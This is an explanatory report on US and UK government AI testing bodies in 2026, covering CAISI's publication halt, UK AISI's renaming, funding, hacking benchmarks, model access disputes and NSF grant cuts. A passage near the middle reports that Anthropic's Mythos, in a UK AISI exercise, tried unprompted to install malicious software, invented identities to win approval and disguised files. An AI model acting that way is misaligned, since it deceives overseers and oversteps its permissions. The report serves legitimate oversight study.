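Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the next report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), followed only a week later, on 23 July, before the planned release of the model's weights. The two institutes tested Kimi on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never produced an exploit that would let an attacker run code of their choice, whereas the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the flaws. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, Kimi reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models.

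DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve both harmless and harmful purposes. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed it with the centre and published it in October. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered anyway. The government chose chemistry as the subject, but the partnership dates from February 2025, and Scale, not the government, announced the results. DualChem is therefore better evidence of earlier plans than of what officials would approve after June.

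NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the November document, is a draft on how to measure uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what that person already knows. A model may give detailed information about toxins and still add little danger if its users could have found the same facts in a textbook. The draft was open for comment until 22 February. It appeared 16 days after the Associated Press report, too late for the reporter to consider it.

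However, the July reports contradict the claim that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The claim is more accurate for reports on particular models after 23 July, since no new ones are known. That gap had reached 124 days when the uplift draft appeared. But 140 days passed between the Kimi K2 evaluation of December 2025 and the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation of May 2026, when no halt was in force. The length of the later gap is therefore weak evidence that the June instruction still applied in the autumn.

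### American models were already missing

CAISI had stopped publishing reports on particular American models after 2024, so the June instruction did not end a regular series. It may have prevented new reports, but nobody has shown that CAISI was about to publish any. The instruction's known effect on reports about Chinese models is a delay of a few weeks at most.

American models now appear in the centre's publications mainly for comparison. CAISI named them in its GLM-5.2 assessment, but its discussion of Kimi K3 gives only averages for "the most cyber-capable" American models, without naming them. This could reflect new caution about American companies, or it could be because the Kimi K3 report was a preliminary one, written in haste with British co-authors, but two reports are too few to tell.

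CAISI has examined some American models since the halt was first reported, or at least had recent results for them. Transformer cites two people familiar with CAISI's work who said testing and research were continuing as before. It also reports that CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the government restricted access to the model. The Journal's sources said internal evaluations continued. For the Kimi comparison, the two institutes used American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which normally requires the developer's help. Either institute could have arranged that access, so the comparison does not prove that CAISI had it.

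However, Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer because UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. Or it may have reported vulnerabilities on condition that the companies kept them private. A full record of CAISI's tests would settle this, but it has published no count since May, when it gave a figure of more than 40 evaluations.

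### A new name and closer White House control

CAISI was renamed CAISSI in the autumn, but its tasks changed little on paper. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same tasks as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", and still includes "unclassified evaluations" of dangerous capabilities. The relabelling will mislead anyone who counts the centre's publications by searching for "AI", because the November draft has "SI-Driven Uplift" in its title.

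The change in who supervises the centre could matter more. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials there could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has publicly identified an altered report, and the two July assessments predate the arrangement. But an informal chain of command makes interference hard to detect, because an adviser who discourages a report by telephone may leave no written record.

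### The security case and the secret framework

*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet on the June order, says the order is meant to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure. Secrecy can serve that purpose. Merve Hickok, a critic of the order who heads an AI policy nonprofit, concedes that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Secrecy also protects the test. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models overfit to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on familiar questions without having the general skill. Scale therefore withholds DualChem's questions.

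These are good reasons to withhold test questions and the details of working exploits, but weaker reasons to withhold scores. The Kimi K3 report describes how far the model got in a simulated attack without giving instructions for a real one. Reports on weaknesses in American models are more sensitive, but CAISI could delay them until the developer had fixed the problem, or publish the conclusions without the method. And the order's classified process covers only hacking, while the Journal describes a halt on model assessments in general.

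*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) mainly criticises gaps in the order's oversight. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Companies that take part will presumably learn their own scores, but academics, journalists and smaller companies cannot find out where the government set its threshold or whether it applies it evenly. Hickok contrasts this with drug approval and environmental permits, where the government publishes its criteria and courts or independent experts can later examine the records.

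On 1 August, officials completed the order's voluntary framework for reviewing models, but they had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the nonprofit's August request under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme. On 1 September, the group sued four government bodies, including Cairncross's office and the Commerce Department.

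The government soon released 132 pages but blacked out nearly everything of substance. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little beyond confirmation that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. TechRadar reports that the White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret. That is plausible for the tests but much harder to defend for the list of participating companies or the scheme's legal authority, since disclosing these would not help anyone hack a computer.

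### Hostility, rivalry or ordinary secrecy

The administration probably did not want the testing to stop, since it created a second testing process, asked Congress for a larger CAISI budget and allowed a draft on measuring dangerous uplift. As far as anyone has reported, Burns lost his job because of his former employer, not his research. Some facts do suggest hostility to safety work. Trump repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and his adviser David Sacks had warned that an overzealous testing process would slow the release of models, whoever ran it.

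Rivalry between agencies better explains the halt. The order was a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted model evaluation to give more weight to security, according to the Journal's report in Hindustan Times. Some officials resented the order because they thought it gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, and some saw the halt as a bid by Cairncross for control. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to keep its powers. On this account, officials stopped the reports to settle who would speak for the government about AI models. That would also explain why the pause was apparently meant to last only until the order was implemented, and why reports on foreign models resumed before then.

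Ordinary secrecy is also part of the explanation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing either. What was new in June 2026 was that officials outside the Commerce Department, including the national cyber director, reportedly decided what the centre could publish, which secrecy under a contract with a developer would not have required.

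The evidence so far best supports the view that a struggle for control, justified by real security concerns, interrupted publication. This view relies on accounts from anonymous officials, some of whom were probably on the losing side. The records below could confirm or refute it.

| Missing record | If hostility was the cause | If rivalry was the cause | If ordinary secrecy was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
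| Text of the June instruction | Bars all assessments, with no end date | Gives another office a veto over reports | Limits publication of specific sensitive details |
| Tests per month | Fall across the government | Fall at CAISI and rise at the NSA | Stay steady |
| Drafts and emails | Officials discourage the research itself | Finished reports wait while offices argue | Staff write a full version and a public summary |
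| Later publications | Few on any subject | Resume once one office has won | Continue without exploitable details |

The number of tests run each month would be the most useful of these records, and the government could publish it without naming the models or describing any weaknesses.

### What outsiders lose when results stay secret

Other researchers cannot replicate a test they have never seen. The Kimi K3 report, for example, gives Kimi's score as 32% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, so another laboratory can run the same 41 tasks and compare its result. If the scores differ, the reason might be that one team gave the model better tools or more time.

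Published results also let readers judge how strong the evidence is. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten. From that result, a statistician can calculate a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0% to 45% for its true success rate. An official who heard only a summary might think the model far more reliable than the evidence shows if told it "can carry out the attack", or dismiss a danger that ten attempts cannot rule out if told it "usually fails".

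CAISI also places models on a common scale, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time. CAISI uses the scale to estimate how far Chinese models trail American ones, but the estimate depends on which tasks are included. CAISI and UK AISI estimated Kimi K3's position from ExploitBench alone and warned that its margin of error was therefore wider than for other models. Without the published method, readers could not have known that the comparison rested on one kind of hacking.

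Secrecy also makes other people's work slower and more expensive. A university group that knows which safeguards failed a government test can study why, and a company can avoid a model that is easy to hijack. If only the developer and a few agencies see the results, each outside team has to rediscover the weakness, usually with less access. Secret testing may still make a model safer, because the developer can fix the problem, but other companies may have the same flaw and never hear about it.

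The public loses an independent check on the claims in companies' system cards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have promoted independent evaluation firms as a check on their companies, but the Associated Press notes that the companies can restrict those firms' access or stop using them. Developers also give CAISI access voluntarily and could refuse it, but a public agency can at least tell Congress if they do.

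## The UK institute after it dropped "safety" from its name

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the United States dropped "safety" from its own testing centre's name. The British institute (UK AISI) stopped working on bias and freedom of speech, but it continued to study alignment, loss of control and AI's influence on people's opinions. Governments of both main parties funded it, and it published findings on new American models after its US counterpart had stopped. The name change therefore did not in itself end the research. The British case is weaker evidence about the effect of American politics, because UK AISI was much larger than the US centre from the start. In September 2026 the White House also reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from UK AISI.

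### What the new name removed and added

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the name change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris. Some of his language resembled Vance's. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised that Britain would end a decade of slow growth.

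The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The government also announced closer work with defence scientists and the national security agencies. Kyle promised in the release that the institute's work "won't change".

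The original remit was wider than Kyle implied. When Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in November 2023, it asked its staff to explore all the risks of AI, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of it, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Kyle told Parliament in a written statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair since its foundation, agreed that it had focused on security from the start. He and Kyle may well be right about how the researchers spent their time. If the researchers did little work on bias before 2025, removing it from the remit ended little research.

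Kyle said other parts of his department would deal with bias, and his letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a programme that supports ways to reduce bias and discrimination (Kyle, 2025). This is nominally displacement, but he did not mention any staff or money moving with the subject. The programme is also a poor substitute for some kinds of research, because UK AISI can examine a model before its release, which most outside researchers cannot do. Critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, feared a move away from safety and towards national security, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

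In the same letter, Kyle kept loss of control within the institute's remit, writing that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the government could not ignore this. Four months later, Howard Lutnick limited the American centre's tests to "demonstrable risks". The two governments chose similar names for their institutes, but the British government was more explicit about keeping the most speculative part of the old programme.

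### Whether research on society ended

The institute stopped listing bias among its interests but continued other research on AI's social effects. In May 2025, three months after the renaming, the trade association techUK (2025) reported that the institute was investigating whether AI could cause widespread social disruption and manipulate human opinions. The AI Security Institute later listed "human influence" (the use of AI to change people's views and reduce their autonomy) and "societal resilience" (how society can cope as important sectors adopt AI) among its research areas.

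The institute also completed some of this research. It ran large-scale experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive and published the study in Science, according to its website. In June 2026 it published another persuasion study with researchers at Oxford. A government that wanted to keep its scientists away from speech-related research would have had good reason to stop both projects, because persuasion is close to misinformation, one of the two social harms in the 2023 remit. However, researchers can study how well a model changes minds without judging which political claims are true.

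Ministers describe the work more narrowly than the institute does. Asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding powers, Baroness Lloyd listed as examples cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and risks from autonomous systems, but did not mention persuasion, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Such statements give the wrong impression that the institute's social research ended. The institute continued much of its programme under a new name, and the work on bias is the clearest candidate for research that stopped or moved.

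### Budget, staff and grants

The government has published figures for the institute at irregular intervals, and they cover different periods. The table puts them in order.

| Date | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million | The taskforce that became the institute |
| March 2025 | £5 million | Challenge Fund for outside researchers |
| June 2025 | £240 million | The institute, for the four financial years from April 2026 |
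| Around early 2026 | £66 million a year | The institute's stated annual funding |
| Around early 2026 | More than £15 million | Grants for outside research, total |
| October 2026 | £120 million | Additional investment, period not stated |

The June 2025 sum came from the government's Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. It was part of a £2 billion AI programme, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The annual report of the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, includes the £240 million in a research budget for 2026–27 to 2029–30 (DSIT (2026) calls it "continued investment"). That averages £60 million a year, about 9% less than the £66 million the institute reported as its annual funding. Without more money, its budget would have shrunk slightly, and by more after inflation.

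The additional £120 million changed this. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) assigns the money to testing, research and technical standards. If it covers the same four years, the average rises to £90 million a year:

(£240 million + £120 million) ÷ 4 = £90 million

The same package included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The government is therefore accepting large contributions from companies whose products it checks, though for a different institution.

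By the end of the 2025–26 financial year, the institute had more than 100 technical staff, according to DSIT. The government has not published yearly staff numbers, so the pace of hiring before and after the renaming is unknown. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) observe in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute attracted leading technical experts even though it pays less than private companies. Staff also have priority access to the national research computing programme, which is worth more than £1.5 billion.

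### Eight times or six times the American budget

Commentators have described the British budget as about eight times or almost six times that of the American centre. Both ratios are correct, but they compare different sums. The higher one compares £60 million (about $81 million) with the American centre's regular budget of $10 million, and the lower one compares £66 million (about $89 million) with about $15 million, which includes half of the centre's two-year loan. These conversions use the rate of about $1.34 to the pound implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converted the additional £120 million to $161 million in October 2026.

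| British budget | Ratio to $10 million | Ratio to $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| £60 million (four-year average) | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| £66 million (stated annual funding) | 8.9 | 5.9 |

Transformer counted the loan and gave the ratio as "almost six times", which matches the bottom right figure. Mint's *AI oversight* compared £66 million with the regular $10 million, a ratio of nearly nine at the October exchange rate. The commonly quoted "eight times" fits either the four-year average or, with a weaker pound, the higher figure. None of these ratios includes the additional £120 million.

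Donald Trump's return to office could not have caused the gap in staff size, because it already existed under Joe Biden. The larger staff makes the British institute more robust. If ten specialists leave a staff of more than 100, the others can probably keep the main tests running, but a centre with a third as many people might have to stop working on a subject after the same loss.

### Public work by half-year

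The examples of public work below have known dates. The list is incomplete and leaves out many of the institute's shorter technical reports.

| Period | Model tests made public | Other research and grants |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | Two joint pre-deployment tests with the US institute | – |
| January–June 2025 | – | Challenge Fund, research agenda |
| July–December 2025 | – | Frontier AI Trends Report, based on tests of many models |
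| January–June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 | New estimate of growth in hacking skills, persuasion study with Oxford |
| July–November 2026 | Kimi K3, with the US centre | Letter to the prime minister on control of AI |

The examples range from hacking and persuasion to human control over AI, but they cannot show whether the volume of research rose or fell. The institute also maintains Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which DSIT describes as an international reference point. Such tools may affect the field more than a single report does, because other laboratories can use them for tests the institute never planned.

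The Trends Report combined results from several years of testing. According to the UK government, the best models completed under 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. That year a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that would normally require up to ten years of experience. In biology and chemistry, models outperformed researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously couldn't do. These findings concern dangerous capabilities, the part of safety research that hardly appears in papers at academic conferences.

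DSIT said the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. This figure is not comparable with the American centre's count of more than 40 evaluations, because one model can undergo several evaluations. Nobody has matched the institute's reports to the models it tested, so the share of its tests that became public is unknown.

### How the institute measures skill at hacking

UK AISI measures models' hacking skill as a length of time, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Staff estimate how long a human expert would need for each task, such as finding flaws in web software or working out what a program does without its source code. Models then attempt the tasks in isolated environments. A model's time horizon is the longest task length at which it still succeeds 80% of the time. If a model completes 80% of the one-hour tasks but fails most of the four-hour ones, its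 time horizon is close to one hour.

In November 2025 the staff estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months, or grew by a factor of 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 they had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which means almost sixfold growth in a year. Two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. The institute said it was unclear whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

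It also published the weaknesses of its method. The time a task takes a person does not always match how hard it is for a model. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the tests cannot show where the best models start to fail. To keep the results comparable, the staff limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Without that limit, the models succeeded so often that the staff could not calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what an attacker could get from the same model by using more tokens, although the tests cover only some of the skills a real attack requires.

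The staff also compared models that anyone can download with those that companies keep on their own servers. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The American centre had placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models, but it compared a broader range of capabilities. A reader needs both estimates to ask whether Chinese developers are closer to the leaders in hacking than in other skills.

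In such capability tests, researchers remove many of the restrictions that ordinary users encounter to find out what a model could do in the wrong hands. When they test safeguards, they leave the restrictions in place and measure how well these prevent misuse. A model can do badly on one test and well on the other. An unrestricted model that is poor at hacking may be less dangerous than a skilled one whose filters occasionally fail.

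Some tests also reveal behaviour staff were not looking for. In the summer of 2026, researchers gave Anthropic's Mythos a complex exercise and halted it after about an hour, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. Without specific instructions, the model had tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewritten files to make them look harmless. The institute said risks of autonomy and deception had never before emerged so clearly without explicit prompting. One exercise cannot show how often the model would behave this way, but it does show that the institute was still studying deceptive models, a central subject of alignment research, after "security" replaced "safety" in its name.

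### Whether developers act on the findings

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the department's annual report, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged some of the institute's findings in their system cards. This shows that the companies read those findings, but it is harder to establish whether they fixed the weaknesses and whether they would have found them without the institute.

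The broadest evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study by Stephen Casper and three colleagues for Harvard's Belfer Center. They collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and specialised organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, which contained 1,120 findings about leading models. They classified 211 of the findings as adverse, about an identifiable model or developer, and indicating what could be a safety hazard under the companies' own safety policies. Of those 211, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

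For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly linked to the finding. Governments took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form, but only one case led to binding action.

These figures are a lower limit on how often evaluations change what companies do. A developer that fixes a flaw after a confidential British report would not appear among the 25, and security teams have good reasons not to describe every fix. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that system cards often leave out the details of outside tests, which makes it hard to trace a fix to a finding. The Belfer Center's sample also consists of published reports, while the institute does much of its work with developers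 in private, when the model is easier to change. But companies like to advertise their responsiveness, so the lack of documented responses is some evidence that many findings led to little change. The 86% covers all outside evaluators, and UK AISI's own rate could be better or worse.

Even a documented repair may not last. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that companies often update their systems without giving outside testers access to reassess them. After such an update, a government report describes a model that customers no longer use. As of December 2025, a few collaborations with government institutes had included access to a model's written reasoning or internal company documents, but access to models' inner workings remained very limited.

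### Access depends on the companies and on Washington

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Members of Parliament asked in 2025 about giving it statutory powers, but in November 2026 it still relied on developers' goodwill. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that a company controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator or pays one. An invited tester may have to accept restrictions on what to report, and a short deadline can weaken the methods. British funding protects the institute from the conflict of interest that would come with depending on fees from the companies it tests, but it could still lose access to their models.

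On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting the British institute test it first, although American bodies had received access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

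Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their next models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the office whose head had reportedly told the American centre to stop publishing in June. A senior US official defended the request because "they're American companies" and said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

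The damage seems to have been limited. A government spokesperson told LBC that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September (*PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said its staff were evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he did not name all of them, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan conceded that a country reliant on other people's technology had to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement was.

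A delay of a few weeks could still matter, because testers who receive a model after its release can publish their findings, but the developer can no longer fix the problems before customers start using it. The episode also means that American politics had affected the UK institute, which serves as the comparison. The US government did not need to negotiate with the British government, because it could ask the companies.

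### How far the contrast isolates politics

Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024, and Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. His government soon disbanded DSIT, the institute's parent department, and moved its work to a larger ministry. Lionel Tarassenko warned in the House of Lords that the reorganisation would take 12 months, or three generations of AI models, according to Computer Weekly. The institute still published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 that same month, so the reorganisation does not appear to have interrupted testing, at least in the short run.

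Burnham's support for the institute was unusually open. At the end of November he asked it to publish a letter from its staff briefing him on the growing risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The staff wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The warning also supported Burnham's case for an international agreement on AI, which he wanted at the G20 summit he would host in 2027, so his request doesn't show that he would publish findings that were awkward for him.

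Any of three differences unrelated to hostility toward safety research could explain why the British institute published more than the American one. The British institute had more money and staff before 2025. British civil servants normally keep their posts when the government changes, whereas most of the American institute's staff were still on probation when Trump took office. Most leading developers are also American, so a British minister has less reason to fear that a critical report will hurt a domestic company.

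Leadership is a less convincing explanation for the American centre's silence. The centre had no permanent head after July 2026, but the British institute also had an interim director for part of this period, Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ. A shift towards security does not explain the silence either, since both institutes made that shift and appointed or worked with people from the security services.

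The American centre published no reports on new American models after the joint tests of 2024, while the British institute had reported on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 by May 2026. The companies' wish for secrecy cannot fully explain the difference, because the same companies let the British institute publish at least some results. But the terms of the two bodies' agreements with the companies may differ, and the British institute's staff is three times as large, which gives it more time to write reports.

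This contrast is strongest from February 2025 to August 2026, before the reported White House request. If British access had fallen sharply afterwards, the two institutes might have looked more alike, and comparing their output would have understated the American centre's losses.

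## US university research and federal grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the computing research at American universities, cancelled more than 1,700 grants in 2025. Officials mainly targeted work on diversity and misinformation, and probably few of the cancelled grants concerned AI safety. NSF's dedicated AI safety programme had taken its last applications in January 2024, as planned, and its closest successor had not funded a project by late August 2026. The greater threat to academic safety research is that NSF has made far fewer new grants since 2025. Nobody has counted how many of the missing grants would have gone to safety, so there is not enough evidence to say whether academics did less safety research.

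### Federal support before 2025

*Trust Issues*, from the Federation of American Scientists, provides the best estimate of earlier support. The federation's analysts searched NSF's database for AI grants from the computing directorate, which funds most of the agency's AI research, for fiscal years 2018 to 2022. They drew 100 abstracts at random for each year, removed those that were not about AI and sorted the rest by hand. About 6% of the AI money went to robustness and safety, which here means keeping systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions or under attack. Interpretability and fairness each received about 2%. None of these shares clearly rose or fell, although government strategy papers increasingly emphasized "trustworthy AI".

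In 2023 NSF opened a programme specifically for AI safety. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two fiscal years for about nine projects a year. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of this. Applicants had to define precisely what safety meant for their system and show with proofs or experiments that it met the definition. The call covered monitoring for unexpected behaviour, reverse-engineering a model's internal logic, and systems that competently pursue the wrong objective, which is the central worry of alignment research. It excluded defence against attackers, and therefore most work on jailbreaks.

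The projects were further from current AI safety research than the call for proposals suggests. NSF announced 11 in the first round, worth $10.9 million. Most dealt with robots, self-driving cars, power grids or general methods for systems that learn by trial and error. Only two were plainly about generative AI, one at Harvard and one at the University of California, Los Angeles, with a partner in Illinois. Silva would probably class papers from most of the others as reliability research, so the programme could have disappeared without much effect on Silva's count of conference papers.

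### What became of the programmes

The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call had only two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF set both before Donald Trump returned to office, so the programme ended as planned rather than being cancelled. No third deadline fell in Joe Biden's last year as president, though a friendlier government than Trump's might still have paid for another round. The funded projects also continued after the programme closed. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who combine computing with physical machines, lists a later award to George Mason University for testing self-driving software. Another project under the partnership with Open Philanthropy tests its methods on small autonomous cars and runs until July 2027, according to the grant-search service GrantEngine.

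NSF also supports a network of AI institutes. One of them, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), received $20 million from NSF and NIST in 2023 and was still awarding grants in 2026. Its fourth round of small grants gave just over $515,000 to five teams. One team is making the AI in autonomous drones safer. The others study public trust, AI training for health workers and how local governments regulate AI. TRAILS is therefore better evidence that research on "trustworthy AI" survived than that research on dangerous AI did.

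Another institute, AI2ES, worked on trustworthy AI for weather and climate forecasting. According to Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications, NSF gave AI2ES about $20 million over five years and declined to renew it in 2025. The company's blog also reports that NSF has renewed other AI institutes but has no open competition for new ones. Climate research was out of political favour by then, which could explain the decision, but institutes also lose renewals for scientific reasons.

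| Programme | Money | Position in 2025–26 | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million over two years | Closed to applications, some projects running | Planned end |
| TRAILS | $20 million from 2023 | Running | None, apart from wording |
| AI2ES | About $20 million over five years | Not renewed in 2025 | Expired award, cause unclear |
| Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace | – | Active, but closed to education proposals | Partial cut |
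| AI Forge | $750,000 to $3 million per project | No projects by late August 2026 | New programme |

AI Forge is the research programme on interpretability, control and robustness that Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan called for. NSF runs it with DARPA and CAISI. By 26 August 2026, 129 institutions had joined its online forum, but the forum had no open challenges, active projects or published results, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. Universities had therefore been unable to apply to an NSF programme specifically for AI safety for at least 31 months, the first 12 of them under Biden. They could still apply to NSF's general computing programmes, which had always provided most of the money.

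### How NSF chose the grants it cancelled

NSF published a new statement of priorities on 18 April 2025 and cancelled more than 1,000 grants within a week, according to Zhang (2025), in *Funding Cuts Hit STEM Career Pipelines*. Researchers could not appeal the cancellations. On its page about the new policy, NSF (2025) names diversity, environmental justice and misinformation as examples of subjects that no longer fit its priorities. The page does not name AI safety, and it lists AI among the administration's priorities.

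The same page tells applicants that there is "not a list of words" to avoid. But in February 2025 two NSF officials told NPR (2025) that staff were searching tens of thousands of existing grants for hundreds of terms related to diversity. Most of the terms came from an October 2024 report by Senator Ted Cruz, who had also compiled a list of 3,483 "questionable projects", according to The New York Times (2025). Cruz's list does not fully explain the cancellations. Of the 1,041 cancelled grants that the GitHub user seanthimons (2025) analysed in *NSF Grant Terminations Under the Trump Administration*, 469 (45%) were on it.

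The Urban Institute, a think tank, compared the wording of cancelled and surviving grants. NSF had cancelled about 4% of its active projects. Nearly 90% of these contained words such as "diverse" or "equitable", compared with about 50% of the survivors, according to Campus Reform's *NSF cancels $1.1B in grants, most tied to DEI programs*, an article on a conservative news site. From these figures one can work out how likely a grant was to be cancelled:

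- with such words: (4% × 90%) ÷ (4% × 90% + 96% × 50%) ≈ 7%
- without them: (4% × 10%) ÷ (4% × 10% + 96% × 50%) ≈ 0.8%

Grants containing the words were about eight times as likely to be cancelled, but 93% of them were not cancelled. The words are common because NSF judges applications partly by their wider benefits to society, which have included opening science to more people. An AI safety researcher who had promised to recruit a diverse group of students could therefore have come under suspicion for a sentence unrelated to the experiments.

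A grant's subject probably mattered more than its vocabulary. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) reports that in a parallel review, NIH ended awards for research on sexual and gender minorities 32 to 41 percentage points more often than other awards, even after an adjustment for how many listed terms each contained. If NSF's reviewers behaved similarly, a safety grant with a few listed terms was less likely to be ended than a study of discrimination.

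### How many of the cancelled grants concerned AI safety

By 21 May 2025, NSF had cancelled 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*. Two thirds of them came from the directorates for science education and for the social sciences. *NSF Summary*, an earlier count by Grant Witness, a crowdsourced database of cancelled research grants, lists about 1,040. The computing directorate accounted for 85 of these, worth $44.6 million, but Grant Witness does not report how many of the 85 concerned AI.

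The estimates from before 2025 give a rough sense of how much safety research lost. If all 85 grants were about AI and NSF picked them without regard to topic, then at the earlier shares of 6% for robustness and safety and 2% for interpretability, about $3.6 million of the $44.6 million was for safety research. The true loss in this group was probably smaller, because many computing grants are not about AI and officials were targeting other subjects.

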